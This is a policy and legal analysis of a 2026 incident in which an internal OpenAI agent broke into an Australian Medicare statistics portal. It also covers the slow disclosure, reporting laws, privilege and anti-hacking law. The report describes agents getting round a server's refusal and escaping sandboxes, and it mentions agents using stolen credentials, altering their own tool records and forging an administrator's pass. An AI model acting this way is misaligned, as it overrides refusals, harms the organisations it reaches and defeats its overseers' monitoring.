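Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, holds data on more than 27 million people, according to VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026). The agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a separate and rather old portal where researchers download totals, such as billing rates and the cost of medicines. It didn't get into the Medicare system itself. Services Australia runs both.

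OpenAI had asked an internal model, running without the usual public safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then tried the Medicare portal, which rejected some of its requests, and found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password.

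Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agent had chosen to "scale the fence". The comparison is fair, but part of the site was open to everyone. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) points out that the portal exists to let anonymous visitors download data. The agent was therefore entitled to be there at first, and had good reason to visit for its task, but its actions became unsanctioned when it got round a refusal.

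OpenAI told the public less about what happened next than it had already told Services Australia. In the email of 10 September, it told the agency that its model had created a small test file on an internal server and read it back. It also mentioned parts of internal program files and settings. OpenAI told the press that the information accessed "included aggregate health statistics and internal file names". Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said the agent had written files to the server, and Novaknown noted that nothing in OpenAI's published account supported that claim. The government and OpenAI therefore seemed to disagree, although both accepted that the agent had written at least one file.

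OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or left itself a way back in. The government has also found no sign that the agent reached personal records or the rest of the agency's network. ITPro reports that the portal doesn't hold individual records, which is the best reason to believe that the model didn't reach patient records. That conclusion therefore depends much less on how well anyone searched the logs.

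The number of affected sites is less certain. Albanese named three others that the agent might have used: the Institute, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the Victorian health department. Marles called those contacts "entirely normal" and said they had involved only public information. That description doesn't seem to fit the agent's failed attempt to access the Institute's non-public data, which did no known harm but wasn't normal use. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's apology at the end of September covered all four. By 10 October, OpenAI had notified Australia about a sixth government site, according to *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a post on a blog that tracks such incidents.

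### From the inbox to the prime minister

OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion internally by 12 August. Four weeks later, it emailed Services Australia at an address the public can use to report security flaws. In the five-paragraph email, OpenAI called the issue a "security vulnerability", named the affected page, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays The Guardian's reporting.

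Services Australia's cybersecurity team found the email at 2:12 p.m. on Friday 11 September, in what the documents call a "daily sweep" of the inbox. It had arrived 35 and a half hours earlier, on Thursday. A check every 24 hours would have found it sooner, so the team must have skipped Thursday's check, overlooked the email or checked at irregular times.

The team began sorting and assessing the report on Friday. On Monday 14 September, it started testing whether the flaw was real, and Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up". Work to secure the portal was also under way, and analysts in the agency's round-the-clock operations centre continued the investigation overnight. On Tuesday 15 September, the team confirmed the flaw with help from its penetration testers, who are paid to attack the agency's own systems.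 The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency that also runs the national cyber security centre, the same day.

The documents show that the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI's email, which would be Saturday 19 September. Gallagher had heard earlier that week. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on Tuesday 22 September. In New York on 24 September, Australian time, Albanese announced the intrusion after speaking to Sam Altman.

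| Period | Length | What the delay cost |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August: OpenAI hadn't yet recorded the intrusion, and the agency hadn't noticed it | Up to 54 days | The flaw stayed open, and the evidence got older |
| 12 August to 10 September: OpenAI knew but hadn't told the agency | At least 29 days | The agency lost a chance to close the flaw about a month earlier |
| 10 to 11 September: the email was unread | 35½ hours | Another day and a half of exposure |
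| 11 to 15 September: the agency assessed and confirmed the flaw | 4 days | A weekend passed before testing began |
| 15 to 19 September: the Signals Directorate knew, but the prime minister's office and the coordinator didn't | 4 days | Nobody whose job was to coordinate a national response could start |
| 10 to 22 September: the agency hadn't asked OpenAI for details (this overlaps the three rows above) | 12 days | Investigators worked without the evidence OpenAI had offered |
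| 19 to 24 September: the prime minister's office knew, but the public didn't | 5 days | Other organisations had less time to check their own systems |

The warning reached the prime minister's office 92 days after the intrusion. The government was responsible for nine days of that delay and OpenAI for at least 29. During the remaining days, an alert at either OpenAI or the government might have revealed the intrusion.

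None of these delays is known to have caused damage, so their effect was mainly to increase risk. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said in November that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation had once been about two and a half years, and that AI had cut it to about ten hours. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports the figures without giving a source. If Burke is right, the delay in reading the email was by itself more than three times as long as the time it now takes to exploit a flaw. His figure may not apply to this portal, because the flaw wasn't public and perhaps nobody else knew of it. But OpenAI couldn't have been sure nobody else knew, since its own model had found the flaw without being asked to.

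The agency was right to test the claim before passing it on, because a public inbox receives plenty of mistakes and hoaxes. Its twelve-day wait before asking OpenAI anything is much harder to understand. The email offered evidence that the agency couldn't get elsewhere, and the agency could have asked for a transcript while it tested for a flaw. It made contact three days after the prime minister's office heard about the incident, which suggests that political attention prompted the call.

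OpenAI's choice of inbox was partly defensible. Organisations set up such addresses to receive reports of flaws, and the email did reach the people who could fix this one. But the same inbox takes reports from hobbyists who have found a flaw and gone no further, whereas OpenAI was the operator of the model that had broken in. Opening the email by stating that an OpenAI model had broken into a government server would probably have moved it up the queue, and a telephone call to the Signals Directorate would have been better still.

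OpenAI also had a chance to raise the intrusion at a much higher level when Altman met Marles in early September, about a week before the email. Marles said afterwards that Altman hadn't mentioned it. OpenAI's security team had known about the intrusion for roughly three weeks by then, but it isn't clear whether Altman knew. If he didn't, OpenAI had failed to pass a security team's findings up to its leaders, as it had with the message boards in May and June.

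### OpenAI's reasons, and the hearing

OpenAI first said it had delayed because it was checking the facts. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says in the apology that it had wanted to complete its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, and accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

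Checking before reporting has some merit. OpenAI was reviewing billions of runs, and a government that received a stream of false alarms would soon stop reading them. A report that misidentifies the files an intruder touched can also send investigators to the wrong machine.

But this is a much better reason to delay explaining the incident than to delay reporting the flaw. OpenAI didn't need to know why the agent had done it, or whether it had done the same elsewhere, to tell the agency which page was vulnerable. Anthropic moved much faster, trying to notify its victims three days after identifying its first three incidents, although it had far fewer cases to sort through. On 20 July, OpenAI itself had asked Hugging Face to replace exposed credentials while still working out what its agents had done.

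On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted most of this criticism before a joint parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney. Altman had declined to appear. Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports. He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly, monitor training more closely, and review agents' activity in tests back to November 2025. He supported mandatory reporting of breaches.

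Kwon also told the committee that the breaches were accidental and "not super sophisticated". This makes the delay look worse, though it may have been meant to reassure. If the break-in took little skill, many other people could have done it during the weeks when OpenAI knew about the flaw and the agency didn't.

Kwon said the models had accessed the sites "in ways they were not directed to". OpenAI went further in its written apology, saying they weren't "authorised" to do so. The written apology is more accurate, because an agent is allowed to do many things that nobody directed it to do, such as opening a second web page, but it isn't allowed to get round a refusal.

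At the same hearing, Anthropic said that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised dealings with Australian government systems. However, Anthropic was reporting on its own search, and its first search for such incidents had missed one.

### What the agency could check for itself

Services Australia and OpenAI each had about half of the evidence. The table shows which records the victim and the operator each hold in a case like this one, and what investigators can learn from them. The government hasn't published what its investigators found in these records.

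| Question | What the victim's administrators can check | What depends on the operator's records |
|---|---|---|
| Is the flaw real? | They can reproduce it, as Services Australia had by 15 September | Very little, although a good description saves time |
| What did the agent read? | Its requests, and often the size of each reply | The full text of each reply, in the transcript |
| Did it change anything? | New or altered files and their dates, compared with backups | The changes it attempted, including those that failed |
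| Did anyone else use the flaw? | Other visitors' requests | Nothing |
| Was a person directing it, and what had they asked for? | Almost nothing | The prompt, the transcript and the staff's login records |
| Where is the data now? | Nothing after it left the server | Stored transcripts, copied files and any training data made from them |

Administrators can use the sizes of a server's replies to work out the most data an agent could have taken through its requests, without any help from the agent's operator. Suppose an agent sends 300 unusual requests to a server, and the logged replies total two megabytes. The agent can't have taken a 50-gigabyte database through those requests. Administrators would still have to check whether the server had sent data anywhere else.

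Administrators could use the test file to check OpenAI's honesty and the quality of its records. A small file created at about 4:30 a.m. on 19 June would be a trace of the agent on a machine that OpenAI didn't control. Five such files would show that OpenAI's account was incomplete. Albanese spoke of "files" in September, so it would be useful to know how many the investigators found.

The agency's logs were also the only evidence on an important question, whether anyone else had used the flaw. OpenAI knew of one visitor who had, but others could have done so before or after, because the flaw required no account. The delay mattered because organisations delete old logs. If the agency kept its logs for 90 days, those from 19 June would have expired on 17 September, a week after OpenAI's email and two days after the agency confirmed the flaw. A warning on 12 August would have left the agency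 36 days to save them. Services Australia's real retention period may be much longer, but OpenAI had no way to know that when it decided to finish its own investigation before warning the agency.

As in the Hugging Face case, the victim couldn't have told from its logs whether a person was giving the orders. The portal didn't require a login, so there was no account to trace. A network address might have led investigators to OpenAI or to a cloud company that rented machines to OpenAI. Without OpenAI's email, Services Australia would probably have recorded an unknown intruder, if it had noticed one.

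For the same reason, the account of the agent as a researcher that wouldn't accept a refusal depends largely on OpenAI. The portal's logs could confirm the refusals and what followed, but not the agent's purpose. There is no particular reason to doubt OpenAI's account of that purpose, and OpenAI's agents behaved in similar ways elsewhere. But a victim should ask to read the original transcript rather than a summary.

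Victims may also want the operator to delete whatever the agent took, while investigators need the operator to keep it. A sensible compromise is to seal the transcript, delete all other copies, and tell the victim who can still open it. This matters more when the model was in training, because later models may be trained on its transcripts.

### The taskforce and the rapid review

When Albanese announced the intrusion, he also set up a taskforce for an "urgent and immediate review" of whether the government's procedures suited incidents caused by AI and whether anyone had broken the law. The Signals Directorate helped with a forensic investigation, which was also meant to establish whether the agent had affected other government systems. Gallagher asked for the portal's data to be moved to the government's newer, better-protected site for public data. OpenAI set up its own local taskforce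 on AI cyber risk, but that taskforce has no role in judging the case.

The tabled messages show that government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the intrusion before ministers were ready. Such worries are normal in any government, but they can distort a response, because while staff arrange the announcement, other owners of similar old portals haven't heard that agents are getting into them.

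The government published 18 recommendations from the review on 10 November and accepted all of them. It didn't publish the findings or the report itself, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the prime minister's department led the review, with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Office of AI, the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia.

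Services Australia was therefore helping to review an incident in which it had left an email unread, and the coordinator was reviewing a process that had left him or her uninformed for nine days. Their knowledge was necessary, but because they were involved in the events, an outside reader also needed to check the findings. Marles said the report "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections in place". That may be true of the Signals Directorate, but it is a surprising conclusion to draw from a case in which an agent got into a government server and the government learned about it from the agent's operator.

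Some secrecy is reasonable because a full description of the flaw could help someone attack similar portals. The government could still publish how many files the agent wrote, whether the portal's logs matched OpenAI's account, and whether anyone else had used the flaw. None of this would help an attacker much once the agency had fixed the portal.

The government seems to have accepted that its old systems were part of the problem. The home affairs department has ordered a stocktake of government systems by March 2027 to find weak settings that AI agents could exploit, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. The stocktake is probably the most useful result of the case so far, because it would also help against human intruders and agents whose operators never notify the government.

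### Why the police did not investigate

In September a police referral seemed quite likely. Marles said the incident "definitely does raise questions about whether the law has been broken", and Albanese said the government would consider whether to refer it to the police. Several Australian AI experts called for a prosecution.

In early November, the Australian Federal Police answered a question that Kate Chaney, an independent MP, had asked at a hearing in October. It said it "has not received a formal report of crime", had not begun an investigation and saw no need for further action "at this stage", as quoted in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. By early December there appeared to be no public sign of a later referral, an investigation or a decision by prosecutors.

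The police reply doesn't establish HeadTopics's claim that the agent accessed the data "without breaking any current law". The police had received no formal report and apparently saw no reason to open a case without one. They hadn't investigated and cleared OpenAI. When a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, he didn't answer directly.

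The government hasn't explained why it made no formal report. The harm was small, and prosecutors might struggle to prove criminal intent when a company says that its model acted on its own. The government also had reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, because it wants AI companies to train their models in Australia and believes this would give it more "access and influence" with them. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted. Hugging Face, a private company, reported its break-in to the police before it knew who was responsible, but the government apparently made no such report even though it knew.

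A formal report could have given police a basis for seeking OpenAI's prompts, transcripts and staff messages, even if no charges followed. Without one, Australia had to rely on what the company offered. A report could also have led to a published legal conclusion, which would help the next agency that receives such an email.

### The law planned for 2027

The government had already decided in July to legislate national standards for AI, and the Medicare case added to that plan. Ministers announced in November that the law would set up an AI safety regulator with power to impose large penalties. Companies developing the most advanced models would have to manage serious risks, allow independent tests of their models and report incidents quickly. The government expected to give more details by the end of 2026 and to introduce the law in parliament in 2027.

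The duty to maintain security controls would apply "across all stages of development and deployment". This matters because the agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal model, and a law that covered only products on sale would not have applied to it. The ministers say the rules will apply to companies that wish to operate in Australia. This gives the regulator some power over a foreign company that tests its models abroad, but very little if that company does no business in Australia.

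The review recommends that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which is more tentative than some headlines suggest. The ministers' separate announcement goes further by promising a duty to report. Nobody has yet said how long companies would have, and the effect of a deadline would also depend on when it starts. If companies had 72 hours from discovering an incident, OpenAI would have had to report this one by 15 August, 26 days before it did but still 57 days after the intrusion. A reporting deadline can't shorten the weeks before discovery unless the law also requires companies to monitor their agents.

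HeadTopics adds that companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. This seems wise, because OpenAI found the Medicare case by searching its own records, and a company that expects punishment for whatever it finds has a reason not to search. To qualify for protection, a company should have to hand over its evidence as well as send a notice.

The review also suggests options for a new crime of "failure to prevent". A company could be guilty if a model it had developed caused harm and it hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Prosecutors could concentrate on the company's precautions. Burke said there should never be "an argument that someone didn't know the computer was loaded". In the Medicare case, a court would presumably ask why a model without its usual safeguards had open access to the internet, and why nobody noticed for up to 54 days what the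 model had done with that access.

The regulator will also need people who can judge such precautions. The Australian Computer Society, which publishes Information Age, asked where the plan provides for these staff. The society represents technology workers, so it has an interest in the answer, but the question is a good one. The AI Safety Institute is supposed to carry out the independent tests, and people who can read millions of lines of agent transcripts are scarce even at the companies that produce the transcripts.

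## What the law asks: notice, legal privilege and criminal liability

California's duty to report AI incidents has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect a year later. The European Union has a reporting duty for the most powerful general-purpose models, and Australia is still drafting one. These duties probably did not cover the intrusion at Hugging Face, and they are even less likely to have covered the Medicare intrusion.

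### Three reporting laws

California's law, SB 53, requires developers of advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. An event counts in any of four cases:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
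- A catastrophic risk comes about, killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than a billion dollars of damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

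The EU's AI Act instead requires reports of "serious incidents". These are events in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers must report them "without undue delay". The code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets specific deadlines in days.

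| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | Two days for critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
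| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

These reports go to a government office and don't have to go to the organisation that the agent broke into. Older data-breach laws don't solve this problem, because they mostly require whoever held the data to give notice, and when an agent does the damage, its operator may be the only one who knows.

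### Would OpenAI have had to report?

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the known damage was far below a billion dollars, so only the deception category could apply in California. Arnold and Llerena thought in July that OpenAI's agents might have deceived the company, or might just have tried every available way to solve their task. They thought the exception for tests probably didn't apply, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking in a controlled environment, not to produce an attack on a real company. They considered a material increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, because nearly any improvement in a model's abilities adds some risk and the actual harm was limited.

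The evidence of deception is now stronger, because agents altered some of their own tool records and forged an administrator's pass. OpenAI saw no effect on the logs its monitors ultimately receive, so a lawyer could argue that the agents tried and failed to subvert the monitoring. Whether the incident showed increased catastrophic risk is still a matter of opinion, but hundreds of agents attacking a company together, with nobody directing them, seems fairly good evidence that it did.

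California took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their reports, so he didn't have the best evidence of deception when he made that judgment. A spokesperson for the office later defended the law, saying it was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

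The exception in California's AI law covers a test designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI was testing for hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exception when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The definition also requires the model to deceive its own developer, a limit that has received less attention. The Mythos 5 agent at the UK AI Security Institute deceived outsiders and perhaps the Institute, none of whom had developed it, so some of the clearest deception in any of these cases might fall outside the definition.

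The Medicare intrusion is easier to classify. The agent got around a server's refusal, but it injured nobody and isn't known to have deceived OpenAI, so OpenAI would not have had to report the intrusion in California even if it had noticed it the same day. The intrusion almost certainly falls outside the European definition too, unless a small test file on a government server counts as serious harm to property.

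Hugging Face is a closer case under the European rules. It rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, which might count as serious harm to property, and the code's five-day category explicitly includes cyberattacks. But the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on models not yet on the market, and an unreleased research model did most of the damage. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* points to Article 55, which requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks from developing them as well as from selling them. That is a good argument for applying the Act here, at least to a company that already has such a model on the market.

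### Has anyone filed a report?

No report on either intrusion under any of these laws appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that none was filed in California, where the public can't obtain incident reports through records requests, according to CalMatters (2025), and legislators and the governor may receive redacted versions. The state's first summary is due in 2027. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held it, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

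OpenAI might also have mentioned the incident in a risk summary to the state. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, large developers must give the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Those summaries are confidential too. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities about the incident, KQED reports, but didn't say what it had told them.

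Even a compulsory report would have needed only four items, according to the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Two sentences could meet most of these requirements without mentioning the alert of 27 June.

Arnold and Llerena want a lower threshold for reporting. They object mainly that a developer must now work out whether a model was deceptive and dangerous before it knows whether to report, when reporting is meant to help the government find that out. They would require developers to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, or expose failures of safety and security. A developer could send a brief notice first and the details once it had dealt with the emergency.

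This would produce many more reports. In 2026, OpenAI alone notified more than 100 organisations of possible misconduct by its agents, and some of those cases were trivial. But a state office can surely read a hundred short notices, and it would have learned of the pattern much sooner than the press did. OpenAI now wants SB 53 strengthened, according to Mission Local, although it opposed an earlier, stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

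### Why companies have lawyers hire the investigators

Because the required notice is so brief, the detailed account of an incident stays with the company, and often with its lawyers. After a serious breach, a company commonly has a law firm hire the forensic investigators, and CrowdStrike's work for OpenAI assisted outside lawyers in this way. In the United States, attorney-client privilege may then protect confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and it can extend to an expert who helps the lawyer understand the facts. The work-product rule may also protect documents that a party prepares because it expects litigation, though an opponent with a strong enough need can sometimes get them.

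Neither protection covers the facts themselves, as the US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* in 1981. A company can withhold an engineer's memo to its lawyer about an alarm, but the engineer may still have to testify about the alarm. A company also cannot protect ordinary records by sending them to a lawyer afterwards. In a lawsuit, OpenAI would probably have to hand over the incident ticket of 27 June and relevant transcripts, because it made both in the normal course of its work.

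Courts have also refused to protect forensic reports that lawyers commissioned. The best-known case concerns Capital One, an American bank from which an intruder took data on about 100 million people in the United States in 2019. The bank's law firm signed an agreement with Mandiant, a forensic company, for a report on the causes. Customers who sued the bank asked for the report. In May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to produce it, and a district judge upheld the order the next month.

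The judges asked whether Mandiant would have written much the same report if nobody had expected a lawsuit. The bank had trouble showing that the report would have been different. It already had Mandiant on retainer for this kind of work, the new agreement described essentially the same services, and the first payment came from money the bank had classed as a business expense. The bank later gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants.

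A federal judge in Washington ruled similarly in 2021 against the law firm Clark Hill, which had shared its report with IT staff and the FBI. Australian courts ask whether legal advice or litigation was the report's dominant purpose. In 2024 an appeal court refused to protect Deloitte's report on the 2022 breach at the telephone company Optus, which had publicly presented the review as a way to learn what had gone wrong.

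The retailer Target did better in 2015 because it ran two investigations. One team worked for its lawyers, and another ran an ordinary investigation into how the intruders had got in. The court protected most of the first team's material from disclosure.

There are reasonable arguments for secrecy. An engineer who let a dangerous run continue will write about it more honestly if the memo can't be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Lawyers also need to know the most damaging facts before they can advise on whom to notify.

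But steps taken to keep a report privileged can make it less useful. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed lawyers, forensic investigators and insurers for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that some lawyers told investigators to leave out recommendations, restricted who could read the findings, or asked for no written report. The Capital One ruling gave lawyers more reason to do this.

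Withholding findings under privilege is especially harmful to others when an AI agent is responsible. Victims such as Services Australia need the operator's transcripts, and other AI companies need to know how the agents got out because they use similar sandboxes and training methods. Privilege can also discourage a company from admitting outside researchers, because showing them a lawyer's confidential findings may end the protection. A sensible company would copy Target and give victims and researchers the full results of the ordinary investigation. It could then keep its lawyers' advice private without hiding what happened.

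### The American anti-hacking law

This care matters partly because prosecutors and plaintiffs might use the findings. The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Mondaq summarises the basic offence as obtaining information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation or by exceeding it. Practically any computer connected to the internet is protected.

Lack of authorisation is the easier element to establish in the Hugging Face incident. Spill's *AI Agents and the CFAA*, a repost of an essay by the law professor Orin Kerr, argues from earlier appeals court decisions that authorisation depends mainly on authentication. Visiting a website open to everyone is generally authorised, but getting past a password without permission is not. The agents used stolen credentials, so their access was clearly unauthorised under that test.

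The case of the Medicare portal is less clear because the portal required no login. But making a page public doesn't give visitors permission to run instructions on the server behind it. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a student whose worm had spread across the early internet, partly because he had used features of other people's computers in ways unrelated to those features' purpose. The same reasoning would probably cover what the agent did to the portal.

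Intent is much harder to prove. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, writes that a person who knowingly used an unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would certainly have committed a crime. A prosecutor faced with an agent would have to reason as follows:

1. The CFAA applies to "whoever" commits the offence. Federal law defines that word to include companies as well as individuals, but not software. A court also has no way to take a plea from a program or send it to prison.
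2. The possible defendants are therefore the operator and its staff. A company usually answers for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work, at least partly for its benefit.
3. An agent isn't an employee. However incriminating its chain of thought may be, no court is known to have treated a model's reasoning as its operator's state of mind.
4. The prosecutor must find a person who meant the access to happen. If there is one, the agent was that person's tool, and the case is fairly ordinary. The people behind GTG-1002 would have no defence in saying that Claude had typed the commands.
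5. If nobody meant it to happen, the basic offence is missing an element.

In 1986 Congress changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" in this part of the Act so that people who entered a system by mistake or through carelessness wouldn't be criminals. The Act mentions recklessness only in connection with damage. Someone who deliberately breaks into a system commits a more serious offence if they recklessly damage it, but recklessly letting a program break in still doesn't count as intentional access. Morris hadn't wanted his worm to do so much harm, but he had wanted it to enter other people's computers, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted that.

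Techdirt notes that Anthropic's cases are a little different. Anthropic's staff did instruct Claude to break into machines, but they thought the machines were practice targets. A mistake like that is strong evidence against criminal intent.

Amazon tried to stop the AI company Perplexity from sending its shopping agent to Amazon's site. In the summer of 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports.

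The ruling helps developers whose customers misuse their agents, but it helps OpenAI much less, because OpenAI was both the user and the developer in its own tests. It also concerned agents acting at a user's direction, so it doesn't settle who accessed Hugging Face when nobody had directed the agents there. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) stresses the judges' warning that courts should be cautious about extending an anti-hacking law to new technologies.

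### The Australian offence

The closest Australian offence is in section 478.1 of the federal Criminal Code. A person commits it by intentionally causing access to restricted data, or a change to it, that they know is unauthorised. Restricted data means data behind an access control system, so the portal's public statistics wouldn't count, though its internal files and settings might.

Causing the access is fairly easy to prove in Australia, because a person's conduct only has to contribute substantially to it. OpenAI's decision to run the model surely did. Intent and knowledge are again harder to prove.

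Australian law allows more ways to prove a company's state of mind. Prosecutors can show that a company tacitly permitted an offence, for example through a corporate culture that tolerated it. The emails in which OpenAI employees warned executives about weak monitoring would be relevant evidence, but they would not be enough, because a company that monitors its tests badly hasn't necessarily tolerated hacking. This may be why Australia's rapid review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence.

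### What earlier warnings change

According to Just Security, most ordinary US crimes require the defendant to have known the relevant facts, but not to have known that the conduct was illegal. An operator may be surprised by its first incident but not by its tenth, because each warning adds to the facts it can't plausibly deny knowing.

What OpenAI's staff learned about the package store on 27 June and 5 July doesn't show that anyone expected an attack on an outside company. That conclusion would change if someone had noticed at the time that an agent had used a stolen Hugging Face credential on 13 May. From 20 July OpenAI certainly knew what its agents could do. If it had then run the same test with the same model and network, it could hardly have called a second attack an accident.

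Even so, knowing about a risk isn't the same as intending the result. Suppose a company finds, as Anthropic did when it replayed one of its incidents, that a model attacks a real business in 69 percent of runs, and then deliberately repeats the test on the live internet. An American prosecutor could argue that the company had accepted the break-in as part of the test, but a defence lawyer would answer that it had hoped for a run without an attack. Australian law defines intention to include awareness that a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which might make the prosecutor's argument a little easier. In either country, the argument would be unlikely to succeed if the company had only a vague report of odd messages between agents.

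Different employees may also have known different things. In 1987 a US appeals court let jurors add together what several employees of the Bank of New England knew. Jurors applying that approach to OpenAI would combine what the May team, the June responders and the July responders knew. Other courts have been wary of this approach, and combining employees' knowledge doesn't create an intention that none of them had.

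Experiments on an agent's tendency to misbehave are among the best ways to prevent another incident, but they also produce evidence that the company knew about the problem, which gives companies an incentive to avoid them. A company that does so for this reason is still at legal risk, because US courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge when someone believes that a fact is very probably true and takes steps not to confirm it.

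### Criminal and civil claims

Only the government can bring a criminal charge, and it must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt. A victim can sue for money and usually has to show only that its account is more likely true than not.

The CFAA allows both, but a civil claim still requires a violation of the Act, so it raises the same problem of intent. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats a company's liability under the Act for an autonomous agent's conduct as an open question. Hugging Face's losses would be easy to show, since the Act counts the cost of investigating and restoring systems, and the usual minimum for a claim is $5,000.

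Negligence is a more promising claim, because the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone intended the intrusion. The victim would have to show that the operator owed it a duty of care and caused the loss by failing to take reasonable precautions. The earlier warnings matter much more here, because a court could ask whether a reasonable company would have stopped the run on 27 June or restarted its tests on 7 July, and whether it should have foreseen that agents that had broken out once would do so again. The operator might reply that US courts often restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

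Wilson Sonsini notes that the Perplexity ruling leaves open claims in contract and in tort (civil wrongs such as negligence). A contract claim requires an agreement between the two sides. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer and had presumably accepted some terms of use, but it probably had no agreement with most of the organisations its agents reached.

### Where the inquiries stood in December 2026

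The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, has gone furthest in seeking evidence from the companies. On 14 October it sent civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand was 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It told Curi that individuals at other AI companies had received such demands, but did not name the people or the companies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* suggests that the agency could compel the companies to testify before Congress. This seems to be a mistake, because the FTC takes testimony for its own investigations.

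By early December the FTC didn't appear to have announced a complaint or a settlement. It can't bring criminal charges, and its other powers don't fully fit these cases, because it has to show unfair or deceptive conduct that affects consumers and the break-in at Hugging Face mainly harmed a business. The agency might have a stronger case over the 53 images from ChatGPT users that OpenAI's agents leaked, or over any safety claims in the companies' marketing that their internal records contradict.

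Senator Hawley's inquiry has produced less. In a letter of 9 September, he asked OpenAI 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October for answers and documents (Reuters, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*). OpenAI's spokesman responded at the time that the company had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report (AP, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach*, 2026). No formal answer, subpoena or hearing appears to have become public since.

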